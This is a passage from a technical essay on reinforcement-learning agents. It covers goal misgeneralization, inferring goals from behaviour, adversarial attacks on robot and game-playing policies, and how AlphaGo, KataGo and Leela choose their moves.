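The adversary also needs a way to find distinguishing levels. In the main experiments, ACCEL's edits couldn't turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one, so if the original distribution contained none, ACCEL had none to train on. With edits that could make this change, ACCEL could prevent goal misgeneralization even when the original distribution had no distinguishing levels. The level generator or the edits must therefore be able to produce levels that separate the proxy from the goal, but the designer doesn't need to identify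 the proxy.

### Learning from levels without rewards

Regret-based training needs a correct reward on the distinguishing levels. The Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation, or ACE, a proprietary method that Armstrong and colleagues tested on CoinRun, needs only images from them:

1. The agent trains on ordinary levels, with the coin at the right-hand end, and records which situations gave a reward.
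2. It explores 50 levels with randomly placed coins, moving mainly right, and saves images from the first 50 steps. It receives no rewards there.
3. ACE compares the two sets of images and produces two candidate reward functions. In this experiment, one corresponded to reaching the right-hand end and the other to getting the coin.
4. A person looks at an image of success under each candidate and picks the intended one.
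5. The agent trains for another 100,000 steps on the new levels, using the chosen function as its reward.

Armstrong and colleagues also tried a version that skips the human choice and maximizes the average of the two candidates. It got the coin in 65.42% of levels, compared with 59.13% for the standard agent and 71.70% for the agent that used the human choice. In the level where the standard agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall, the ACE agent went back for the coin.

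These results come from one game, and outsiders can't examine how ACE generates its candidates. The method helps only if a candidate matches the intended goal, which is harder to ensure when a task has many possible proxies. The ACE agent also had extra practice on levels with randomly placed coins that the standard agent didn't. Some of its advantage could come from surviving longer. Giving the standard agent the same amount of practice, with a reward for moving right, would have tested this. Without a comparison to an agent rewarded for randomly placed coins from the beginning, it is also unclear how close 71.70% is to the best achievable score.

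## Inferring a target from behaviour

An agent's training history narrows down what it might pursue, but its behaviour is the most direct evidence. Behaviour is ambiguous too, because many reward functions can fit it, as they did for the agent in the 5×5 room. Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning try to infer reward functions from behaviour, and their results show how much of this ambiguity better experiments can remove.

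### Two kinds of ambiguity

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the observer knows the environment and that the agent behaves optimally in it. A reward function R then fits a policy π exactly when

Q_R(s, π(s)) ≥ Q_R(s, a)

for every state s and action a, where Q_R(s, a) is the return from taking action a in state s and following π afterwards. Many reward functions usually satisfy all these inequalities.

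No experiment could remove all of the ambiguity. Rewards of (1, 2, 3, 4) for four states lead to the same choices as (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1), because only the units and the zero point differ. A constant reward fits every policy in every environment. Amin and Singh call this representational unidentifiability and consider it mostly harmless. Shifting the zero point does matter if the agent can end the episode and the shift doesn't apply afterwards, as with the agent that jumped into a pit to escape a per-step penalty.

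New environments can reduce the other kind, experimental unidentifiability. In Amin and Singh's example, an agent in a grid always takes a shortest path to a square x. It may get a reward only at x, or it may also get a smaller one at a square y on the way. Moving the walls reveals that y is rewarding too. In another layout, the agent chooses y, 4 steps away, over x, 11 steps away. If the agent stays at the square it chooses and discounts rewards by a factor of 0.9 per step, the reward at y must be at least 0.9⁷, or about 48%, of the reward at x.

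Each new environment adds inequalities that the reward function must satisfy, so the set of fitting reward functions can only shrink. An experimenter who could rearrange the environment at will would need very few trials. In Amin and Singh's method, the experimenter first finds the best state by offering the agent choices between pairs of states, which halves the number of candidates each time, and finds the worst state the same way. The experimenter then offers a choice between each remaining state and a gamble on the best and worst states, and adjusts the odds until the agent is indifferent. For 25 states, 16 environments would locate every reward to within 1% of the range.

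Langosco and colleagues' agents were trained with this second kind of ambiguity, since the coin and the end of the level were in different places only in the test. But the method can't simply be applied to them, because it requires the agent to behave optimally in every new environment, and trained policies often don't. With a barrier beside the centre cell, the room agent gets stuck in three of its starting cells, which isn't optimal for reaching the corner or anything beyond it.

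### Goals and mistakes

If an agent can make mistakes, an observer has to infer both its goal and how it turns that goal into actions. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes an agent as a reward function R and a planner p, which turns any reward function into a policy. The pair fits the observed policy π if p(R) = π, and for any reward function there is some planner that makes the pair fit. For example, an agent that runs past a coin may be pursuing the end of the level competently or the coin incompetently.

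It seems natural to prefer the simplest pair. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs the pair, and argue that this doesn't help:

1. Applying p to R gives π, so no fitting pair can be much simpler than π itself.
2. A few extra lines of code turn π into a pair that explains nothing. One such pair has a planner that outputs π whatever the reward. Another has a reward of 1 for doing whatever π does and a planner that grabs the largest immediate reward. A third reverses the signs of both, so that the agent always does what it likes least.
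3. These pairs are therefore about as simple as any fitting pair can be.
4. Reversing the signs of a sensible pair also gives a fitting pair of about the same length. An agent that skilfully seeks the corner is then hard to tell from one that hates the corner and plans perfectly badly.

They also argue that the planner and reward function a human observer would consider reasonable form a more complex pair than the empty ones, because the reasonable pair has to specify every bias in detail. They present this claim as an informal conjecture, and it is the easiest part of their argument to dispute. If the shortest program for π itself works by running a planner on a reward function, the reasonable pair is about as short as the empty ones. Someone could then identify the reward function from that program, but not whether the policy maximises or minimises it.

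Another reply is that the argument would apply equally to physics. One could split the history of the universe into a "law" that lists every event and initial conditions that have no effect, yet physicists still find useful laws. A defender of the argument can answer that physicists, too, rely on more than brevity.

Armstrong and Mindermann allow that goals can be inferred from behaviour, but only with assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational. They say people share such assumptions when they judge each other. *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, a 2022 paper that builds on this argument, adds that anyone who knew both the planner and the policy could deduce the preferences.

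The assumptions are easier to defend for a trained policy than for a person. A CoinRun agent that jumps over monsters and then runs past a coin probably has the skill to reach it. Definitions of goal misgeneralization require competence to rule out lack of skill as the explanation.

### Agent or device

Before inferring which goal a system has, one can test whether a goal explains its behaviour at all. In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) do this by comparing the probability that the system is an "agent" with the probability that it is a "device". An agent chooses actions that bring it closer to some goal, while a device maps its observations directly to actions. The idea comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that it makes sense to treat something as having beliefs and desires when doing so helps to predict its behaviour.

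The observer averages the probability of the observed actions over many possible devices d, each with a prior weight w_d, and does the same over goals u:

M_dev = Σ_d w_d P(actions | d), M_agt = Σ_u w_u P(actions | u).

If both explanations are equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | actions) = M_agt / (M_agt + M_dev).

Orseau and colleagues tried this in a small grid with four coloured balloons. Their devices respond to the last action and the kind of cell in front of them. With six kinds of cell and four actions, that makes 24 situations and about 10¹⁴ possible fixed rules. Their agents seek one of the balloons and take a best action with probability 1 − ε and another one otherwise, where ε can be anything from 0 to 1. The scores below are negative logarithms of the two mixtures, so a lower score means a better explanation:

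| Path | Device | Agent | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circling for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Turning at each wall | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| To the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Random moves for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device (92%) |

Whether a path is better explained by an agent or a device can depend on which hypotheses are considered. One path headed for the magenta balloon, then turned towards the green one. Agents with a single fixed goal explained it worse than devices did (92.1 against 64.5, where lower is better). Agents that could occasionally switch goals explained it much better, scoring 30.3.

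Langosco and colleagues used this comparison to make the definition of goal misgeneralization precise. A policy counts as still pursuing a goal if the agent mixture explains its behaviour in the new conditions better than the device mixture does. They tested the definition in a 20×20 grid:

| Behaviour | Agent | Device | Probability of "agent" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the goal in its training position | 5.7 | 20.8 | Over 0.999 |
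| Goes to the old position after the goal moves | 14.1 | 30 | Over 0.999 |
| Wanders at random from a new start | 72 | 69 | 0.067 |
| Reaches the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | Over 0.999 |

The test separates the misgeneralizing policy (second row) from the one that has lost its competence (third row). But Langosco and colleagues scripted these paths instead of recording them from trained networks, and they made the misgeneralizing "policy" take a shortest path to the old position. The result confirms that the formula classifies clear cases correctly, but it doesn't show how well the formula would work on a real CoinRun agent, for which they say the calculation quickly becomes intractable.

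The room agent is a harder case, and small enough to work out. Treat its runs from all 25 cells as one sequence of 100 actions, and suppose it starts each run facing right. It always moves closer to the corner, so an agent seeking the corner explains every action. In 40 of the 100 steps, however, going up would have been just as good as going right, and Orseau and colleagues' agents choose at random between equally good actions. With 25 possible goals, the agent score is

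40 ln 2 + ln 101 + ln 25 = 35.6,

where ln 101 is the cost of not knowing ε. The device needs only three rules: keep going right, turn up at the wall, keep going up. Its score is 26.1, so the odds favour the device by about 12,000 to 1, even though the agent reaches the corner from every cell.

If each possible agent also has a fixed habit for ties, either "sideways first" or "vertical first", the 40 ln 2 is replaced by ln 2 and the agent score falls to 8.5. The odds then favour the agent by more than 40 million to 1, even though the policy and its 100 actions are the same as in the previous calculation.

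### Maximum-entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, ask how well a particular goal predicts a policy, which gives a number instead of a verdict. Their measure, maximum-entropy goal-directedness (MEG), starts from a utility function U, which assigns a number to each outcome. For every level of expected utility, they find the most random policy that achieves it. This family covers agents of every degree of skill and assumes nothing else about them. In the usual reinforcement-learning setting, a single number β indexes the family. At β = 0 the policy π_β acts at random, and as β grows it comes closer to choosing only the best actions. The measure is

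MEG_U(π) = max_β E_π[Σ_t (ln π_β(a(t)|s(t)) − ln(1/|A|))],

where |A| is the number of available actions and E_π is the average over runs of the policy π. It is the improvement in predicting the policy's actions over guessing at random.

MacDermott and colleagues illustrate MEG with a mouse that can go left or right, with cheese on one side. Suppose it goes to the cheese 80% of the time. The best-fitting member of the family does the same, so its average log probability is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50. Guessing at random gives ln ½ = −0.69, and MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always gets the cheese scores the maximum of 0.69, but so does one that always avoids it, because β can be negative. MEG therefore has the same sign ambiguity that Armstrong and Mindermann identified, although MacDermott and colleagues note that one can fix it by making the score negative for policies that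 do worse than chance.

The MEG score depends heavily on the goal one tests. Suppose a mouse has learned to go right because the cheese was always there. In those conditions it scores 0.69 both for seeking the cheese and for seeking the right-hand side. If the cheese is then equally likely to be on either side, the mouse's score for the right-hand side stays at 0.69 and its score for the cheese falls to zero. MEG measures how well a goal predicts behaviour in the test conditions, so it can't distinguish between two goals that coincide in those conditions.

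If the goal is unknown, one can search a class of utility functions for the one with the highest score. In a small grid with a cliff, MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the goal from one square to four. The optimal policy's score for the official goal fell, since reaching an easier goal is weaker evidence of deliberate pursuit. The maximum score across all the utility functions they searched stayed high, because the policy always headed for the nearest goal squares, which a narrower goal described better.

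The measure is useless if the class of utility functions is too wide. If utility may depend on the actions themselves, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, because some utility function rewards exactly the actions it takes. This is one of Armstrong and Mindermann's empty pairs. If the observer leaves out the variable that the agent's behaviour actually targets, the score can be misleadingly low.

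### Measurements on trained networks

Brown and Young's 2026 measurements on maze agents are closer to practical use because they don't require a model of the agent's planning. Giving each object a single score assumes that an agent's choices are consistent. For example, an agent that picks object A over B 80% of the time, and B over C 80% of the time, should pick A over C 94% of the time. The scores predict choices between held-out pairs accurately, which supports this assumption. Choosing what to measure takes more care with language-model agents. MacDermott and colleagues warn that scoring a language model against the text it outputs would reveal little, for the same reason that scoring a policy against its own actions reveals little. The measured outcomes would have to lie outside the text, such as which files an agent changes or which purchases it completes.

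### A procedure for testing candidate targets

The theory suggests a sequence of experiments that anyone who can run the policy could carry out:

1. **List the candidates.** Write down every target that fits the training behaviour, along with at least one simple rule that has no target in it.
2. **Vary the starts.** Keep everything else as in training, and drop candidates that the policy often fails to reach. A null policy run from the same starts shows which arrivals need no explanation.
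3. **Move each candidate, then remove it.** Let the run continue after contact, so that passing through a target doesn't look like stopping there.
4. **Add barriers.** Place them so that the only route to the candidate first leads away from it.
5. **Separate correlated features.** If the target was always yellow, diagonal and in the corner, offer objects that share only one of these properties, and check that the agent can see them.
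6. **State what remains.** Report every hypothesis that still fits, with the number of runs behind each exclusion.

To infer an agent's rewards in fewer trials, Amin and Singh choose each new environment so that even the least informative response would rule out as many of the remaining reward functions as possible. They prove that this greedy rule needs only a logarithmic factor more trials than the best possible plan. They also simulated agents in 10×10 mazes with rewards of up to 10. Even in the best of many attempts to infer the rewards from a single maze, the largest error on any square averaged more than 5.

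Applied to the room agent, the procedure starts with three hypotheses. The table gives the number of runs, out of 25, that each predicts will end in the top-right corner:

| Hypothesis | Coin in the corner | Coin in the centre | Coin in the corner, barrier beside the centre cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeks the coin | 25 | 0 | 25 |
| Seeks the corner | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Goes right in columns 1 to 4 and up in column 5 | 25 | 25 | 22 |

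The actual results are 25, 25 and 22. Varying the starts rules out neither hypothesis, moving the coin rules out the first, and the barrier rules out the second. The results also fit a hypothesis that isn't in the table, which is that the agent seeks the corner but ignores barriers.

### Is a target only a bundle of reflexes?

The last row of that table does not refer to a target. A sceptic could describe every trained policy this way, as a mapping from observations to actions, and treat "it seeks the corner" as just shorthand for a long list of actions taken in response to particular observations.

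Many policies are purely reactive, but a goal may still predict their behaviour better than a list of their responses. Orseau and colleagues compare a thermostat with a network in the program AlphaGo that plays Go well without any search. The thermostat is a borderline case because "heat when it is too cold" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple. The network is purely reactive, but describing its responses one by one would mean listing a huge number of apparently arbitrary weights, whereas "it tries to win" is short and predicts a great deal.

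When the usual response no longer leads to the usual outcome, an agent with a target should change its actions and still get there, while an agent with only a reflex should repeat the action and end up somewhere else. CoinRun agents that ran on through a passable wall behaved like agents with only a reflex. The evidence from the maze agent is mixed. It finds its way to cheese through mazes it has never seen, which no fixed rule about directions would achieve, but it sometimes stops at dead ends that are neither of its supposed targets.

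Success in such a test is more informative than failure. A policy without memory can't cope with secretly swapped controls even if it has a target, so its failure may only show a lack of skill. Repeating the test with a smaller change, such as a shorter detour, can help distinguish a lack of skill from the lack of a target.

Brown and Young's scores fit an agent that ranks the objects as goals, but they also fit one that has a tendency to approach red things and a weaker tendency to approach crosses. Experimenters could distinguish the two by putting the preferred object behind a long detour and the other in plain view. After allowing for the extra steps, an agent with only approach tendencies should favour the visible object more than an agent that ranks goals would.

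A sceptic can always explain a result afterwards by adding another reflex. A fair test therefore fits both descriptions, the list of reflexes and the target, to one set of experiments and scores their predictions on another set with new kinds of barrier and layout. Either description will predict badly if it needs a new reflex for each layout or a new exception for each failure. If the two descriptions specify the same action in every possible situation, as "follows the table" and "seeks the corner but takes no account of barriers" do for the room agent, no behavioural experiment can distinguish them.

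## Disturbances chosen to make a controller fail

Most of the push tests described so far used disturbances chosen at random or taken from a fixed list. A tester can also search for the disturbance that does the most harm. Pushes found this way have toppled a walking robot that survived every random push of the same strength.

### Why random pushes miss the worst one

Suppose a standing robot can absorb a shove of 60 newton-seconds from any direction except one 2-degree range, where it can absorb only 20. The nearest edge of its basin is then at 20. A tester who knows that range can knock the robot over every time with a shove of 40. If the tester instead chooses directions at random, only one shove in 180 falls within the range, so the robot stays up 99.4% of the time, and there is a 57% chance that 100 shoves won't knock it over at all.

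Random tests are even less likely to find a weakness that only a sequence of pushes exposes. Suppose weaker pushes topple the robot only if ten in a row each come from a particular quarter of all directions, and that quarter changes as the robot steps. Ten random pushes would topple it about once in a million runs, so a test of 1,000 runs has only a 0.1% chance of revealing the weakness.

### The search problem

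Let δ(t) be the disturbance at step t. If it is a sensor error, the closed loop becomes

s(t+1) = f(s(t), π(s(t) + δ(t))),

and if it is a push, δ(t) enters f directly. The tester looks for the sequence δ(0), δ(1), … that makes failure most probable, subject to a bound such as |δ_i(t)| ≤ ε for every component i. The same formulation covers malicious commands and difficult terrain. A result means little without its bound, because a large enough force will topple any robot.

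The policy being tested stays fixed, so an attacker can treat it as part of the environment and use ordinary reinforcement learning to train a second policy against it. This second policy, called an adversary, is rewarded for making the first one fail.

If the search finds a failure, the basin has an edge within the bound. If it finds none, a better search might still succeed.

### Slightly altered observations

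Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, attacked policies for four Atari games, trained with three different algorithms. Each policy received four successive images of 84×84 pixels, or 28,224 numbers between 0 and 1. The attack added

η = ε · sign(∇_x J),

where x is the input and J is a loss that grows as the policy's preferred action becomes less probable. Every pixel thus moves by ε in whichever direction counts against that action.

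Tiny changes to an image can have a large effect on a policy when they are chosen so that their effects add up. If the network is roughly linear and each of the 28,224 pixel values affects the output equally strongly, the combined effect is √28,224 = 168 times the typical effect of equally large changes with random signs, which mostly cancel. *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies* (Kos and Song, 2017) found that calculated changes were orders of magnitude more effective than random noise in Pong. It also showed that an attacker can use the policy's value estimates to choose which images to alter, instead of altering every one.

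In many of Huang and colleagues' tests, an ε of 0.001 cut the score by half or more. Ordinary 8-bit images have brightness steps of about 0.004, so storing the altered image in that format would erase the change, and an attacker would need access to the numbers inside the program. Another version of the attack changed a few pixels by a lot, and in Pong it added a false ball below the real one. Attackers didn't need access to the target network, because changes calculated for another policy trained on the same game usually worked too, though less well.

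More recent work tests simulated robots. Li, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization*, added errors to the observations of policies trained with PPO. They trained 17 policies per method and report median returns:

| Robot | Largest error ε | No errors | Random errors | Strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.075 | 3,081 | 2,923 | 79 |
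| Walker2d | 0.05 | 4,662 | 4,628 | 336 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.15 | 5,048 | 4,463 | −213 |
| Ant | 0.15 | 5,381 | 5,329 | −3,107 |

Random errors reduced the return by at most 12%, while the strongest attack within the same bound reduced it by more than 90%. Young and Pugeault suggest that attackers could exploit chaos in the control loop by repeatedly choosing the small change that leads to the least reward.

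These attacks make the policy choose the wrong actions, which can carry the robot out of its basin without any push or change to the environment's dynamics f. Returns alone don't show where the robot ends up. The four-legged Ant earns reward for moving forward and loses some for effort, so to reach a return of −3,107 it must have spent a long time moving backwards or wasting effort, rather than simply falling over at the start. This suggests that the attacked loop had a different target set. The false ball in Pong is more like the edited activation in the maze agent, since a policy with the wrong location for the ball can keep pursuing it and still miss.

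### Making a quadruped fall

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, trained adversaries against controllers for ANYmal. An adversary lost a point for every step the robot stayed up and earned extra reward for tilting the robot, shaking it or overloading its motors. When Shi and colleagues instead rewarded the adversary with the negative of the controller's reward, it learned to make the robot walk badly but not fall. They also penalized large weights in the adversary's network, because otherwise the attacks jumped between extremes in a way that real disturbances don't.

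The first target was a simple blind controller for a simulated robot walking on flat ground. The adversary could push the robot's body with up to 100 newtons along each horizontal axis. Four standard push tests with the same force limit caused no falls in 1,000 trials, but the trained adversary made the robot fall every time.

People were little better than the standard tests at making the robot fall. Shi and colleagues gave 100 volunteers with a background in robotics five minutes each to topple the simulated robot, using a joystick that controlled pushes and some of the robot's velocity commands. Only three succeeded, and the robot lasted between 4 and 11.5 seconds on average in their attacks. An adversary restricted to similar information and a similar reaction speed needed 1.4 seconds.

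The second victim was Miki and colleagues' controller, which had completed a 2.2-kilometre hike without a fall. Here the adversary had three means of attack:

- velocity commands of up to 0.5 metres per second in each direction and turning commands of up to 0.5 radians per second;
- errors of up to 3 degrees in the robot's estimate of its own orientation;
- forces of up to 15 newtons on each foot.

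Within these limits, none of these alone made the simulated robot fall, but any two together did. On stairs, the adversary turned the robot towards the edge and then toppled it there.

On the real robot, Shi and colleagues used only false commands and orientation errors, since they couldn't reproduce the forces accurately. The attack made the robot lose its balance on flat ground when the orientation error could reach 3 degrees, but not when they limited it to 2. The simulation gave the same results. They report each hardware test as a success or failure, without a failure rate. To avoid damage, they stopped the robot before it hit the ground. Errors of almost 3 degrees also occurred during ordinary indoor walking, so the size of the attack was realistic, although ordinary errors would rarely match its timing.

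A push moves the body towards the edge of the basin. A false command replaces the target set, as a joystick does, and if commands change at the wrong moments, the body may be outside the new basin. An orientation error makes the policy correct a tilt that isn't there. In each case the robot falls because it ends up outside the basin, not because the policy has learned to pursue a different goal. The weakness isn't unique to trained networks, since Shi and colleagues also toppled a simulated robot that used a conventional planning controller.

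### An opponent that barely plays

In the third kind of test, the attacker controls only another player and can't alter the victim's sensors or apply forces at will. *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) used simulated contests between two robots. In one, a humanoid runner has to get past a humanoid blocker and cross a line. Both policies had practised against earlier versions of each other for at least 680 million steps. Gleave and colleagues then fixed the runner's policy and trained a new blocker against it for 20 million steps, rewarding the blocker only for winning.

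The new blocker never stood up. It lay on the ground in a contorted position, and the runner fell over without being touched. To find out why, Gleave and colleagues tested a "masked" runner with the same policy, but replaced its observation of the blocker's position with a fixed, typical starting position:

| Blocker | Wins against normal runner | Wins against masked runner |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 47% | 78% |
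| Adversary | 86% | At most 1% |

Hiding the opponent from the runner made the runner worse against a normal blocker but almost unbeatable against the adversary, so the adversary had been winning by influencing what the runner observed rather than by blocking it.

Blockers that moved at random or not at all won less than 1% of games against the runner, even though random movement produced activations in the victims' networks that were nearly as unusual as those the adversary produced. Being out of distribution was therefore not enough to cause failure, which depended on the particular positions the adversary had found.

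The attack worked less well in other contests. In sumo, the player that falls first loses, so the adversary couldn't lie down and learned to kneel in the centre of the ring. It beat one victim in 88% of games, but against two others it won only 62% and 45%, less than the best normal opponents. It did much worse when both players had four-legged bodies. Gleave and colleagues link this to the adversary having fewer joint positions it could use to influence the victim's observations, 15 instead of 24. Four-legged bodies are also harder to topple, so the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

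The opponent is part of the runner's environment, so replacing it changes f. The runner could easily win from its starting state, as the masked runner shows, but its own actions take its body out of the basin. Unlike the agent that followed the wrong partner from sphere to sphere, the runner doesn't competently reach a different target. Researchers have since used the same approach against programs that play Go.

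### Training against the adversary

Adversarial training uses such attacks as practice. The designer looks for policy parameters θ that do best against the most harmful allowed attack ν,

max_θ min_ν V(π_θ, ν),

where V is the expected return under attack. In practice, training alternates between improving the attack and improving the policy.

Li and colleagues compared a plain version of this with BAR-PPO, their own method. The table gives the return without an attack, followed by the return under the strongest attack:

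| Robot | Plain adversarial training | BAR-PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2,101 → 1,001 | 3,684 → 1,340 |
| Walker2d | 2,095 → 1,270 | 4,732 → 2,699 |
| HalfCheetah | 1,412 → 1,079 | 4,837 → 3,181 |
| Ant | 1,709 → 1,648 | 5,024 → 2,825 |

Compared with standard PPO, plain adversarial training raised the return under attack on every robot but reduced the return without attack by 32% to 72%. Li and colleagues attribute this reduction to training getting stuck, because the strongest adversary lowers the return of fragile policies so much that training can't pass through them to reach better ones. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same dilemma, in which overly strong attacks can make a task unsolvable and policies learn little from weak ones.

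BAR-PPO combines ordinary training with training against the errors that most change the policy's action probabilities, rather than those that most reduce its return. Without an attack, its return is at most 7% below standard PPO's, and it is higher on two robots. The strongest attack still reduces its return by 34% to 64%. These percentages can mislead because they don't show how high the return was before the attack. On Ant, the policy from ordinary training loses only 4% under attack, but its return is so low even without one that BAR-PPO still has the higher return when both are attacked.

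Some methods don't train on attacks at all. They penalize the policy for acting differently when its observation changes slightly. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, prove that the return lost to the worst attack is at most

2R_max · D/(1 − γ)²,

where R_max is the largest possible reward per step in absolute value, and D is the average distance, from 0 to 1, between the policy's action probabilities with and without the attack. With γ = 0.99, this is 20,000 · R_max · D. But no two returns can differ by more than 200 · R_max, so the bound is informative only if D is below 0.01. It explains why the penalty helps without guaranteeing much in practice.

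Andam and colleagues searched for damaging attacks by running 2,328 differently configured attackers for each method and robot. Under attack, the best HalfCheetah policy's return fell only from 4,983 to 4,802, but the best Hopper policy's fell from 2,617 to 1,487. They selected the policies to report partly by their performance under attack, so these figures may slightly overstate the policies' robustness. Testing several types of attacker mattered, because one Walker2d policy kept a return of 3,108 against one type but only 1,603 against another.

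For ANYmal, Shi and colleagues continued training Miki and colleagues' controller, with a 5% chance of meeting the adversary instead of random disturbances. Newly trained adversaries then failed to topple it, both in simulation and on the real robot, even with orientation errors of up to 5 degrees. On each of four terrains, the average error in following commands rose by at most 0.008 metres per second. This is the best result in these studies, but it again lacks a failure rate. Shi and colleagues also acknowledge that their method isn't guaranteed to find every weakness. In another experiment, they retrained a simpler controller against an adversary that pushed from one side, and a new adversary toppled it from the other. A second round of training made it sturdier on both sides.

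Later work extends this kind of training to two-legged robots. *Keep on Going* (2025) limits how many steps the adversary can attack, so the adversary has to learn when a humanoid is most vulnerable. Adversarial training can also help with random disturbances. In *Robust RL Control for Bipedal Locomotion with Closed Kinematic Chains* (2025), a policy trained without it succeeded in only 12% of tests at the highest level of random noise in its commands, and adversarial training raised that rate considerably.

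The runner's weakness was harder to remove. After further training against the adversary alone, it lost only about 10% of games to that adversary but could no longer play well against the normal blocker. Training against both avoided most of this damage, although the normal blocker's win rate still rose from 48% to 57%. Gleave and colleagues then trained new adversaries against the retrained runners. These won at least as often as the first had, but they had to do it differently, by lying in the runner's path and tripping it. The retraining therefore seems to have protected the runner against confusion but not against a physical obstacle.

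## Game-playing agents and the opponents they face

In a game, the opponent is part of the environment, as it was for Gleave and colleagues' runner, so each opponent gives the same policy a different basin of attraction. If π is the policy and ν is the opponent's policy, the closed loop is

s(t+1) = f(s(t), π(s(t)), ν(s(t))),

although in a game with turns, only one of the two acts at each step. The intended target set consists of the finished games that π has won. Its basin is the win region of π against ν, meaning all positions from which π goes on to win. If chance plays a part, the tester has to choose a threshold, such as winning from that position at least 90% of the time. A chess player who is a rook ahead may be well inside the win region against a friend and outside it against a grandmaster.

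### Beating many opponents and being hard to exploit

A tester can play π against many opponents and report the share of games π wins, or look for the opponent that does best against π, called a best response. The exploitability of π is the average result of a best response minus the value of the game, which is the result a player can secure against perfect play. Nobody can compute exploitability exactly for a game as large as Go, but any opponent that reliably beats π gives a lower bound, as Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) explain in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*.

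In rock-paper-scissors, with 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, the value of the game is 0. Suppose that in a crowd of 100 people, 80 always play scissors, 10 always play rock and 10 always play paper:

| Policy | Average result against the crowd | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| Always rock | 0.70 | 1 |
| Rock 40%, paper 30%, scissors 30% | 0.07 | 0.1 |
| Each a third of the time | 0 | 0 |

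"Always rock" does best against these 100 people, losing to only 10 of them, but it loses every time to an opponent who always plays paper.

### What AlphaGo and KataGo play for

In May 2017, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then the world's top player, by half a point, the smallest possible margin, in the first game of a match. According to VentureBeat's *Google's AlphaGo barely beat the top Go player because it avoids risks* (2017), DeepMind's founder Demis Hassabis explained that AlphaGo maximizes its probability of winning rather than the size of the win.

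Suppose one move wins 99% of the time, by an average of 1 point, and another wins 98.5% of the time, by an average of 20. AlphaGo plays the first, because its target set contains all won games, whatever the margin. We can see this from positions where the move most likely to win differs from the one that scores the most points, just as moving the coin revealed the CoinRun agent's goal. An observer who assumed that AlphaGo was maximizing points would mistake these moves for errors.

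In handicap games, the weaker player starts with extra stones on the board. Andy Okun, who reported from the match, wrote that professional players suggested AlphaGo might waste this head start because of the same habit. With three extra stones, it would be ahead from the beginning, play slowly and give its opponent chances to catch up.

*Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019) describes how KataGo, a strong open-source Go program, also learns to predict the final score and the owner of each point on the board. The result of a game is a single noisy bit, and these more detailed targets make learning more efficient. Predicting the score doesn't by itself change which moves a program chooses, but KataGo's objective also includes a term for the score.

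Suppose a program with such a term maximizes p + g(m), where p is the probability of winning, m is the expected margin, and g rises with m by at most 0.02 in total. If the 20-point move gains 0.01 from g compared with the 1-point move, the program now plays it, so the score term ranks the states inside the target set. The program will never give up more than two percentage points of winning probability for any increase in margin.

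### Starting without a rook or a queen

In chess games played at "odds", the stronger player takes a handicap by starting without a piece. These games test recovery from a bad start. A player without a rook should lose against perfect play, so a win also depends on the opponent's mistakes.

Volunteers have adapted the chess program Leela Chess Zero to play at odds. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) and *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) give results for rook odds and for queen odds in return for one of the opponent's knights. Matthew Sadler, an English grandmaster, gives a month of results for knight odds. The score counts a draw as half a win:

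| Leela starts without | Opponents | Thinking time per player | Games | Leela's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A knight | Online players | Blitz (a few minutes) | 551 | 92% |
| A rook | Grandmasters in the world's top 50 | Mostly 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | 59 | 75% |
| A rook | Club players to international masters | 90 minutes, plus 30 seconds a move | 31 | 71% |
| A queen (opponent without a knight) | International masters and a grandmaster | About 3 minutes | 300 | Over 86% |

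Leela did much worse when its opponents had more time to think. Its performance rating at rook odds, calculated from its results and its opponents' ratings, was 2909 in the fast games and almost 600 points lower, at 2321, in the slow ones. Leela played at blitz speed in both, so the gap comes from people playing better with more time. The 71% figure probably overstates Leela's performance slightly, because players who beat it in the first round moved on to knight odds instead of playing a second game at rook odds. No one who beat Leela at rook odds did so with an accuracy below 97%, as measured by another chess program.

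Strong players facing Leela at queen-for-knight odds later got an extra second per move. They played more than 400 games at that speed, and only the grandmaster Jeffery Xiong came out ahead, by 20 to 14. Beating Leela took more than 70 moves on average. Leela often played for closed positions in which the opponent could make progress only by giving back material.

An ordinary strong program is worse at this. Marcogio9 (2024), in *Fine-tuning Lc0 network for odds games*, mentions an earlier program, Komodo Dragon, which won 3, drew 8 and lost 10 games against grandmasters at knight odds. More computation doesn't necessarily help either, as Joshi (2025) found in *Search-contempt*. The table gives win rates against a fixed opponent at queen odds:

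| Positions searched per move | Ordinary search | Search-contempt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 37% |
| 800 | 35% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

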